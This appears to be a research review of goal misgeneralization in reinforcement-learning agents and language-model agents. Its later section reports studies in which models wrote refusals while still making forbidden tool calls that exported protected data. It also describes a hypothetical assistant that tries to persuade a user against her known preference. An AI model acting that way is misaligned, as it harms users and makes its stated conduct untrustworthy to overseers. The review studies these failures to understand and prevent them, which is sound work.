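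Looking inside an agent under ordinary conditions can also mislead. In ordinary levels, a tool for visualizing what a CoinRun critic responds to had shown the critic assigning value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco used the tool on levels with the coin elsewhere, the critic generally no longer assigned the coin positive value. Jacob Hilton, one of the tool's developers, replied that the network had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so more had changed than the coin's position. He still had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

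### Corners, colors and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region in that corner, using a larger region for each agent, up to 16 squares on a side. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese throughout the maze, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

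Agents therefore needed much more variation in the maze than in CoinRun to learn the intended goal. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) reports a similar preference for location in another maze, under every training method used. It suggests that positions may be easier to learn than an object's appearance, or that the agent's inputs may represent positions more clearly. A developer would have trouble predicting how much variation is enough.

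In a second maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line placed at random, so it could not rely on location. It was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects, since the training reward fit both.

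Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that image shrinking could explain such agents' apparent preference for color over shape. The game shrinks the screen before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference by redrawing the objects and using a smaller maze. The smaller maze also cut training from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

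First they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the levels it sees. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the alternative was a green line, many chose the line. The agent receives the screen as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. In the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training. An agent that had learned to find its target in the green grid would therefore go to the green line, while one that used the red grid would go to the yellow gem.

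Further tests on a black background supported this account. Across agents, the strength of the preference for a green line over a red one explained 56% of the variation in preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship and think something else was also involved.

All of these agents had learned to reach the yellow line, typically in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random moves. Retraining with another seed could change an agent's preferences without affecting its performance on the training task. Of 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who tests a single agent may therefore learn little about what the same training would produce next time.

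The last of Langosco and colleagues' games, Keys and Chests, differs from the others because the proxy was never a perfect substitute for the reward. The agent is rewarded for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were nearly always worth collecting, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward and left it with keys it could not use. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

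Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Shimi asked whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" might fit equally well. Later researchers also struggled to define the proxy goal in this game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, they counted the keys an agent was carrying.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

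An agent's training history might show which goal it has learned when its training scores do not. Brown and Young trained maze agents to find one colored shape and then, often, another. They built a mathematical model that predicts the agents' later choices from the sequence of training targets.

The model describes an object by a list φ with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks. An agent's preferences are a list w of ten numbers, and the value it places on an object is

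v = φ · Sw,

where the matrix S represents how easily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. The greater the difference in value between two objects, the more likely the agent is to choose the more valuable one. Training on a target changes w in a single direction, which depends on the target's features, until the target's value reaches a fixed level. The second stage starts from the preferences that the first one left behind.

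Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, that the agent never confuses one with another, and that training raises the target's total value to a fixed level of 1. An agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a red cross ends up valuing red and crosses at 0.5 each. If it then trains on a black cross, the new target already has a value of 0.5 because of its shape. Training adds the remaining 0.5, split equally between the two features, so crosses rise to 0.75 and black reaches only 0.25. Because red is still at 0.5, the agent would now prefer a red ring to a black one, although its most recent target was black.

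Brown and Young's model used the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, including some trained with irrelevant objects in the maze. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to account for a fairly small part of the variation.

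The model's input is a list of training targets, not an agent's score on a robustness test. It works in a small world where the researchers knew every relevant feature. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence. They argue that having many similar sequences partly makes up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason to want repeated runs.

### One agent, two kinds of failure

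The same agent can lose its skills or pursue the wrong goal, depending on the shift. In a talk about their paper, Langosco and colleagues used changing the contrast of CoinRun's images as an example of a capability failure, where the agent can no longer play competently. When the coin is moved instead, the agent still plays well but runs past it. Corruption benchmarks also change image contrast, so a test of that kind would detect this agent's capability failure but not its pursuit of the wrong goal.

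Shah and colleagues give a similar pair of results for an agent in a three-dimensional world. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it was not given, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, another player sometimes showed it the right order, and it learned to follow that player. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they paired it with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it navigated skillfully around the obstacles and followed that player, collecting penalties repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though its input included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to stop.

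Making this agent robust to upside-down images would presumably not have stopped it from following a bad partner, because flipping an image adds no information about whom to follow. These examples show that one kind of robustness does not guarantee the other. Determining whether agents that handle image changes better are also more likely to learn the intended goal would require testing many agents under both kinds of shift.

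The formal definition of Langosco and colleagues, which compares an agent with a device, separated the two failures in their small grid world. However, they tested it on rules they wrote to imitate each kind of behavior, not on trained agents. These examples were clear by design, and a trained network's behavior may be much harder to classify. A rule that always took the shortest path to the real goal also had the same probability of being an agent as the rule that headed for the old one, so researchers still need the reward to tell the right goal from the wrong one.

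In two of Shah and colleagues' other examples, the agent's own skill caused the distribution shift. In one, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into it. The agent trained in 25-step games, where monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it got fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step games. An agent trained in 100-step games had experienced periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained in 200-step games.

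The other agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It kept learning as it played, with no separate test. At first it was so bad at chopping that working faster always earned it more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent never recovered. In both games, a less capable agent might never have reached the situation in which its goal mattered.

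Shah and colleagues found a related failure, involving no reinforcement learning, in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten sample conversations in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" before giving the right answer, even though its instructions said to answer once it knew all the values. A robustness test using only one and three unknowns would not have revealed the problem, because asking at least one question is correct in both cases.

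### Inside a maze-solving network

We can't tell from behavior alone whether a mouse that goes to the corner has any information about the cheese, or whether its skill and its goal are separate inside the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines these questions in one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During that network's training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner of the maze.

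Mini and colleagues first watched the network in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so describing its goal as "go to the corner" would be too simple. Using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the place where the paths split, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese attracted the network more when it appeared nearby on the screen.

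A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, or activations, that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Eleven of the channels appeared to track the cheese. To see whether the network used them, the researchers replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, the network's preferred move where the paths split changed in 40% when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

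Setting just one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, in one of the cheese-tracking channels, often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. The mouse could still find its way, which is good evidence that the network's navigation skill is at least partly separate from what determines its destination. But the control was incomplete, because the mouse was easier to redirect to places near its usual route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese also worked better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

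These channels, which Mini and colleagues say represent a goal, might only represent where the cheese is. A mouse that wanted cheese but had false information about its location would also go to the wrong place. Another of their results fits this reading. They recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that change while the network was running. This made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, often as if it could not see any. Adding the change a second time did not make it more likely to go there. The experiments show how to influence where the mouse goes without showing which activations, if any, make it want to go there.

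*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similar information in a language model agent that navigated grids according to a written prompt. The agent's activations contained information about its own position, the goal's location and several of its planned moves. Its performance held up when the researchers transformed the grid without making the task harder, but irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected it.

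### Toy games, deliberate shifts and the word "goal"

Most of these examples come from small games in which the researchers chose a shift that would expose a particular proxy. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that examples designed to show goal misgeneralization are weak evidence of how common it is. They found the failures of InstructGPT and the agent that follows its partner without designing either to fail, although they could not decide whether InstructGPT's failure counted as goal misgeneralization.

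The other examples took varying amounts of work. The monster game needed considerable adjustment. For instance, the agent at first ran away from the monsters, so the researchers made them faster. They also tried to get a language model that had summarized news articles to invent facts when summarizing essays. It sometimes did, but its behavior looked more strange than purposeful. In the online discussion *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a reader suggested that systems do not usually stay this competent in unfamiliar situations. One of the researchers agreed that this was true of systems at the time but expected it to change as they became more general and capable.

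A single constructed example can refute the claim that robust skills guarantee the right goal, but it can't show how often agents with robust skills pursue the wrong one. A developer would need to know that frequency to use robustness scores as evidence that an agent has the right goal. Shah and colleagues suggest taking many features that stayed the same during training, varying each one in a test, and counting how many lead to goal misgeneralization. The experiments with hundreds of maze agents do something like this for colors and shapes, but not for the features of a realistic task.

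Another reader in the same discussion argued that these were capability failures, because an agent that cannot keep learning will fail when its world changes. The reader pointed out that the tree-chopping agent could keep learning and eventually succeeded. Shah and colleagues reply that continued learning does not remove the problem. Whenever a system acts, its past experience is in effect its training and its present situation is the test. It may do something irreversible before it learns better, as the tree-chopping agent did when trees could not grow back.

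A more capable agent might notice that its training fit two different goals, and then try both or ask someone which was intended. This would help if the agent wanted to do what its designers meant, but an agent can know what people want without acting on it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that she prefers video calls but still tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant. This example shows that such a failure is conceivable, but none of the game experiments tests for it.

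It may also be too strong to say that an agent that always runs to the right has a "goal". Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse goes to some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we could always divide these possibilities further. In their view, measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

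jbkjr and Langosco used "goal" in Dennett's sense, as a description that helps explain what a system does. Most of the experiments do not depend on a stronger meaning, since an agent that runs past the coin fails at its task whether we call the cause a goal or a habit. But the choice of description does matter for predicting the next failure. "Reach the wall" and "keep moving right" fit the CoinRun agent equally well until it can walk through the wall, and a developer who had settled on "reach the wall" would have expected it to stop there.

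## Experiments on training methods: does what protects skill also protect the goal?

Langosco and colleagues got CoinRun agents to pursue the coin by moving it in 2% of the training levels, a remedy aimed at one known proxy. To test whether methods that make agents more robust in general have the same effect, researchers need to train the same kind of agent by several methods and measure its skill and its goal separately.

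The maze experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* come closest to this design. According to the paper's two theorems, a policy with a high average return may pursue a proxy goal if levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare, but a policy with low worst-case regret cannot. The experiments test how far this holds for practical training methods.

### Three mazes with rare exceptions

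In all three environments, a simulated mouse has 128 steps to explore a 13-by-13 grid. A program generates the levels and puts a wall on each square with 25% probability. The mouse receives a simplified map with a separate layer for each type of object.

In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese normally lies in the top left corner, and a distinguishing level puts it anywhere in the maze. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese normally lies on a dish, which may be anywhere. A distinguishing level separates the two, and reaching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish can no longer reach the cheese. The researchers repeated the dish's position in six layers of the map to make the proxy of going to the dish easier to learn. In Keys and Chests, a version of the game that Langosco and colleagues used, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests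 are distinguishing.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 0.001% to 10%, and added runs with 0% and 100%. They tested each agent on 256 new distinguishing levels. They also measured its performance on new ordinary levels and how well it pursued the proxy, so they could tell whether an agent was lost or heading for the wrong place.

### How each method chooses its levels

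Within each environment, all agents had the same type of network and trained for the same number of steps. The methods differed in which levels the agents trained on.

Domain randomization repeatedly generates a new batch of levels from the fixed mix, has the agent play them and updates the agent's network. If 0.1% of the levels in the mix are distinguishing, about 0.1% of the agent's practice will be on distinguishing levels, regardless of what mistakes it is making.

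Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two of every three cycles, it generates new levels from the same mix, has the agent play them without learning, and estimates the agent's regret in each. New levels with high regret replace low-regret levels in the store. In the remaining cycles, PLR trains the agent on levels from the store, favoring those with the highest regret, and updates the estimates. As the agent masters a level, its regret there falls and the level tends to drop out of the store.

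ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds one more step. After each round of training, it copies the levels the agent has just played, makes 12 small random changes to each copy, estimates the agent's regret on it, and adds the copies with high regret to its store. In the main experiments, these changes could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. But once ACCEL had found a distinguishing level, it could fill its store with similar ones.

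PLR and ACCEL both need to know the best possible return in a level. If the shortest route to the cheese takes d steps, that return is

γ^(d − 1), with γ = 0.999,

because later rewards count slightly less. For a route of 20 steps it is about 0.98, so a mouse that walks to the corner and stays there has a regret of 0.98. In some runs, the researchers used a path-finding algorithm to calculate the best return exactly. Developers of more complicated systems usually can't do this, so other runs used an estimate:

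estimated regret = highest return ever achieved in the level − current average return.

This works if the mouse has found the cheese at least once in that level. If it never has, both terms are zero, so the estimated regret is zero too.

### Equal skill, different goals

Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized the goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on new ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy in distinguishing levels.

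In the two cheese environments, every method did well on new ordinary levels, whatever the share of distinguishing levels. Mice that sought the cheese and mice that sought the corner or the dish would therefore all have scored well on a test that varied the walls and the starting square but left the cheese in its usual place. Robustness to new layouts could not predict an agent's goal in these experiments, because the agents were almost equally robust.

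The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, PLR and ACCEL both learned the intended goal when 1% of the mix was distinguishing, with either way of calculating regret. ACCEL with exact regret resisted goal misgeneralization in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Training records support the theory's explanation. In most runs, distinguishing levels made up a far larger share of the levels the two methods trained on than of the mix.

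PLR with estimated regret was the least reliable of the regret-based combinations, and each method's protection weakened as distinguishing levels became rarer. Neither method can replay a level that never appears. When the researchers kept the walls of one maze fixed and tried the cheese in 122 different squares, some agents with good average results found it in most squares but regularly missed it in a few.

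PLR and ACCEL took about twice as long to train as domain randomization in the cheese environments, roughly 80 minutes on a GPU instead of 40, because the agent also plays levels that it does not learn from. Training longer with domain randomization is a poor substitute. In Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With a lower share of distinguishing levels, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

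### When the regret estimates are wrong

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. An agent is unlikely to do well by chance in a level with only three chests, so the highest recorded return stays low and the estimate misses much of the regret. ACCEL therefore had no signal to favor these levels. The researchers think editing levels became a disadvantage because ACCEL also used the faulty estimates to choose which edited copies to keep.

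ACCEL was robust in the same environment when it used exact regret, so the failure seems to come from estimating regret rather than from the aim of minimizing worst-case regret. But calculating exact regret meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for every level, which is feasible only because the mazes are tiny. The less encouraging runs with estimated regret are therefore a better guide to how a system that works in the real world would behave.

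The researchers also tried an adversary that minimizes return instead of maximizing regret. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes this adversary stored, compared with 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even with the cheese in its usual place, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from. So training for the worst case can damage an agent's skill without protecting its goal.

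### Which kind of variety helps

Domain randomization produced many different mazes, but the corner still predicted the reward as well as the cheese did. Brown and Young also trained their agents on a new random maze in every episode. Which features of the target the agents later pursued depended partly on how noticeable those features were to the network. A cross shape had the strongest influence and the color black the weakest. Varying the walls more would not have given the agents any evidence about which feature mattered.

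Another version of ACCEL provides the most direct test of this idea. It also made 12 changes to each copied level, but the last change moved the cheese to a random square. Agents trained this way learned to find the cheese even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. When ACCEL changed only the walls and the starting square, agents could not learn the intended goal from that mix. Both versions made the same number of changes, so the benefit came from moving the cheese.

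A third version could move the cheese but did worse than the one that never moved it, because it kept turning the levels the agent most needed back into ordinary ones. It sent the cheese to a random square only as often as the original mix did, and otherwise put it back in the corner. When 1% of the mix was distinguishing, 99% of the edited copies of a distinguishing level became ordinary again.

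The separation an agent needs also varies. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues only had to vary the coin's position near the end of the level. In Cheese in the Corner, the researchers confined the cheese to a square region around the corner in the rare distinguishing levels. Domain randomization failed for every region size, while the regret-based methods sometimes learned to find the cheese throughout the maze. The form of the agent's inputs also matters. When the dish's position appeared in one layer of the map instead of six, even domain randomization coped fairly well with few distinguishing levels, but the number of layers made little difference to the regret-based methods.

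From 2020 onward, developers promoted regret-based training as a way to make learning more efficient and help agents act capably in unfamiliar levels, not as a way to correct goals. The same method may therefore improve both robustness to distribution shift and resistance to goal misgeneralization, because regret is high both when a mouse gets lost and when it walks past the cheese. The adversary targets both failures without having to distinguish them.

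This supports the intervention sense of "predict" for regret-based training, but not for robustness training in general. Domain randomization is also a robustness method, introduced by robotics researchers to help networks trained in simulation work in the real world, but it protected the goal only when the mix already contained enough distinguishing levels. For regret-based training, the evidence about skill and the evidence about the goal come from separate studies. The maze experiments show its effect on the goal, but the mice were already so good at ordinary levels that any gain in skill would have been hard to see.

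### Feedback from a language model

Developers sometimes cannot obtain a correct reward in distinguishing levels. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* tested whether a language model's judgments could replace that reward. The researchers used the Procgen maze, confined the cheese during training to a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 10.

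The researchers paused an agent's training two thirds of the way through its 75 million steps. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and text versions of 300 of the agent's runs, and asked how the training might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4's response included the fact that the cheese's location never changed. Following its suggestion, the researchers had the agent play mazes with the cheese in random places, but without any reward. They then used GPT-4 to compare about 1,800 pairs of these runs and choose the better one in each. Because it tended to choose whichever run came second, they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

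They used the answers to train a reward model, a network that assigns a reward r to each step. The total reward R of a run is the sum over its steps, and the model assumes that GPT-4 prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training adjusted the network until these probabilities matched GPT-4's choices as closely as possible. The agent then completed its remaining steps in the original mazes, using the learned reward instead of the real one.

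This improved performance with the cheese in new places for seven of the ten region sizes and made no difference for the other three. The agent earned the maximum reward in the training mazes in every case, so its training performance again did not show how its goal had changed. The gain was largest for a region of size 4. For a region of size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place, the new reward did not help. GPT-4's judgments might penalize a mouse for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, but the agent never encountered that situation after the reward changed. A better reward, like a better way of choosing levels, has an effect only if the agent trains in mazes where the two goals differ.

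GPT-4 could supervise the agent without being good at the task. It was right 77% of the time when judging whether a route reached the cheese, but it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. However, half of the routes in that test reached the cheese, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

### Learning more than one possible goal

An agent could also keep several explanations of its reward open until it has evidence for one of them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. They first trained an agent in the usual way, with the coin always at the right end. The agent then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin elsewhere, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each.

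ACE compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded training images and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right end of the level and the other to getting the coin. The researchers built one agent that maximized the average of the two. For another, they showed a person an image typical of each candidate, asked which was correct, and trained the agent for 100,000 steps on the candidate the person chose.

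| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The simple rule gets the coin only by accident. The agent with standard training beat this rule by less than 4 percentage points, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to better avoidance of monsters and other obstacles. The agent that had a person's answer beat the rule by about 16 points. It also turned back for coins it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

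The extra training took only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training, so most of the improvement probably came from a change of goal rather than new skill. But the method needed images from the shifted levels before the final agent was ready, and a developer cannot supply these without knowing what the next shift will be. Two candidate reward functions were enough in CoinRun, where the researchers already knew the proxy. In a richer environment, many reward functions may fit the training data, and a single answer from a person would not be enough to choose among them. The algorithm is also proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how much it depends on the choice of game.

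### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

If a developer can't train an agent in situations that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, the agent might still notice when a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on CoinRun. The agent had trained with the coin at the right end of the level. Whenever it asked for help, an expert agent trained with coins in random places chose its next move. The researchers compared ways of deciding when to ask, at equal rates of asking, over 1,000 levels.

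Five of the methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next move to decide when it should ask for help. For example, it might ask when the probability of its most probable move fell below the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training. All five did better than no help, and about equally well. But the agent mostly asked for help after reaching the wall at the right end, and rarely when it came across the coin. This makes sense if the agent's goal was to go right, because a coin in the middle of the level would give it no reason to be uncertain.

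Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what normal inputs look like and scores how far a new input departs from them. It barely beat the uncertainty-based methods when applied to the screen image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels compared with the background and the monsters. It did clearly better when applied to the activations in the agent's next-to-last layer, but it triggered requests at moments that had no apparent connection with the coin.

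Asking the expert for help at random times beat all five methods based on uncertainty and roughly matched the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because they brought in the expert early in the level, before the agent had made a mistake.

To see how much better a method could do, they trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than the other methods. The policy that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The policy that saw only the agent's activations asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%). It had apparently learned to ask near ledges, where many coins lay.

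Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations do not represent the coin. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that such agents scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. The evidence is indirect, because a policy may not use all the information its network contains, and earlier layers may contain information that is missing from the next-to-last layer. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied did track the cheese, but the cheese's position had varied within a small region during training, so tracking it could help the mouse earn its reward. If training on a perfect proxy leads a network to discard the intended feature, a detector that relies on the network's activations cannot detect when that feature is out of place.

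*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, tested help-seeking in 19 environments, including Procgen games and simulated robot tasks. It compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. The agent had mastered its training tasks but had not interacted with the expert before the test. To choose among policies without seeing the new tasks, the researchers simulated the test by training a weaker agent on a few tasks and having the original agent act as the expert.

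No method was consistently the best, and all performed far worse than a policy trained directly on the test conditions. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the simple kinds of policy the methods considered, not to the simulated test used to choose among those policies. The benchmark scores the reward an agent earns minus a penalty for using the expert's help, so it measures whether asking for help was worthwhile but doesn't distinguish agents that were lost from agents that were pursuing a proxy.

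In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut, who worked on both studies, has since described further tests on CoinRun and a maze. Plaut reports that sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs were ineffective at identifying goal misgeneralization and did worse than the simple rule of asking for help after spending a long time on a level without solving it. An agent stuck at the right-hand wall will eventually trigger this rule, even if nothing on the screen looks unusual to it. But by then it has run past the coin, so the rule helps only where the agent can still go back.

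## Whether safe conduct transfers along with skill in language-model agents

The CoinRun agent rarely asked for help near a misplaced coin, apparently because its network contained little information about coins. Language models usually have the relevant information, since their training data includes a great deal about what people consider harmful. The question is whether they act on it in a new setting.

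A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, functions it can call to search records, send email or transfer money. Developers have done much of their safety training in chat, teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. The relevant distribution shift is therefore from chat to tool use, or from the agent's training tasks to new ones. An agent often remains skilled after such a shift but may not continue to act safely.

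When a model is trained on conversations without tools, writing a refusal also means avoiding harm, so the feedback can't distinguish learning to write refusals from learning to avoid harm. CoinRun training had a similar problem, because reaching the wall and reaching the coin earned the same reward. Once the model has tools, it can write a refusal and still do the harm.

### Refusals in text, actions through tools

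In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models among the strongest available in February 2026. They gave the models simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked for data the models should not have retrieved. In some runs, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while calling the tools that fetched and exported the protected data. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

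Much of the difference between models came from how often they used tools. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other models in 21% to 33%. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. This second comparison is hard to interpret because in four of the six fields any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden, so using tools was nearly the same as breaking the rules.

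In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made matched versions of each harmful request, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools. For each of five models, they counted how many of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. A model's general tendency to refuse therefore could not explain the result.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe call | With a neutral system prompt | With safety reminders |
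|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely as Llama to abandon its refusals once it had tools. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

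The versions with tools also named specific tools in the request, so the wording changed along with the setting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this by keeping the prompts, policies and sampling settings the same and adding only working tools. Models that fully followed the rules in text could still shift to high-risk behavior when given the tools.

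Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They averaged each model's activations over harmful chat requests, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and treated the difference as a direction associated with refusal. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when tools were available. In all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe calls fairly well. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, and fewer than half in most models. When an unsafe call was prevented, it was usually because the model stopped calling tools rather than because it made a safe call.

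The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was close to the one that separates requests a model refuses from those it accepts. So we can't tell from the experiment whether tools made the models worse at recognizing harmful requests or less inclined to refuse them.

### Why safe behavior may be harder to extend to new tasks

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that these failures come partly from a difficulty inherent in safety, because a small change in the task can change the right behavior more when that behavior also has to be safe. The failures might instead have arisen only because developers have trained models on too few agent tasks.

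They measure this sharpness with the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input:

Lip(f) = the largest value of ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖,

where a and b are any two different inputs. Suppose an agent knows the right behavior for one task and faces a new task at a distance of 0.1 from it. If the constant is 0.5, the right behavior for the new task differs by at most 0.05. If the constant is 5, it may differ by 0.5, so the known task is a much poorer guide.

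The theory covers a simple system in which the next state depends on the current state x, the agent's action u and a disturbance w:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t.

The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, which penalizes states x far from zero and large actions u. The matrix Q defines the task by setting which deviations from zero matter most. For each task, the best action is the state multiplied by a matrix K(Q), called the controller. The unsafe controller maximizes the expected total reward under random disturbances, while the safe controller maximizes the total reward under the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

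Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the system,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe).

Here ‖A‖ measures how strongly one state carries over into the next, ‖B‖ measures how strongly actions affect the state, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when R penalizes some actions only lightly. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the extremes of A, B and R coincide. If α is 1, ‖A‖ is 0.1 and ‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖ is 0.1, the safe controller's constant is at least about four times the unsafe one's. If ‖A‖ is instead 0.01, the safe controller's constant is at least about 42 times as large as the unsafe one's.

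The multiplier grows because a system with a small ‖A‖ settles down by itself, so the unsafe controller needs little adjustment from task to task, while the proof's lower bound for the safe controller does not shrink with ‖A‖. For other values the multiplier is below one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe controller varies more sharply than the unsafe one. In the random systems that Slutzky and colleagues simulated, the safe controller consistently varied more sharply, even when the theorem's conditions failed.

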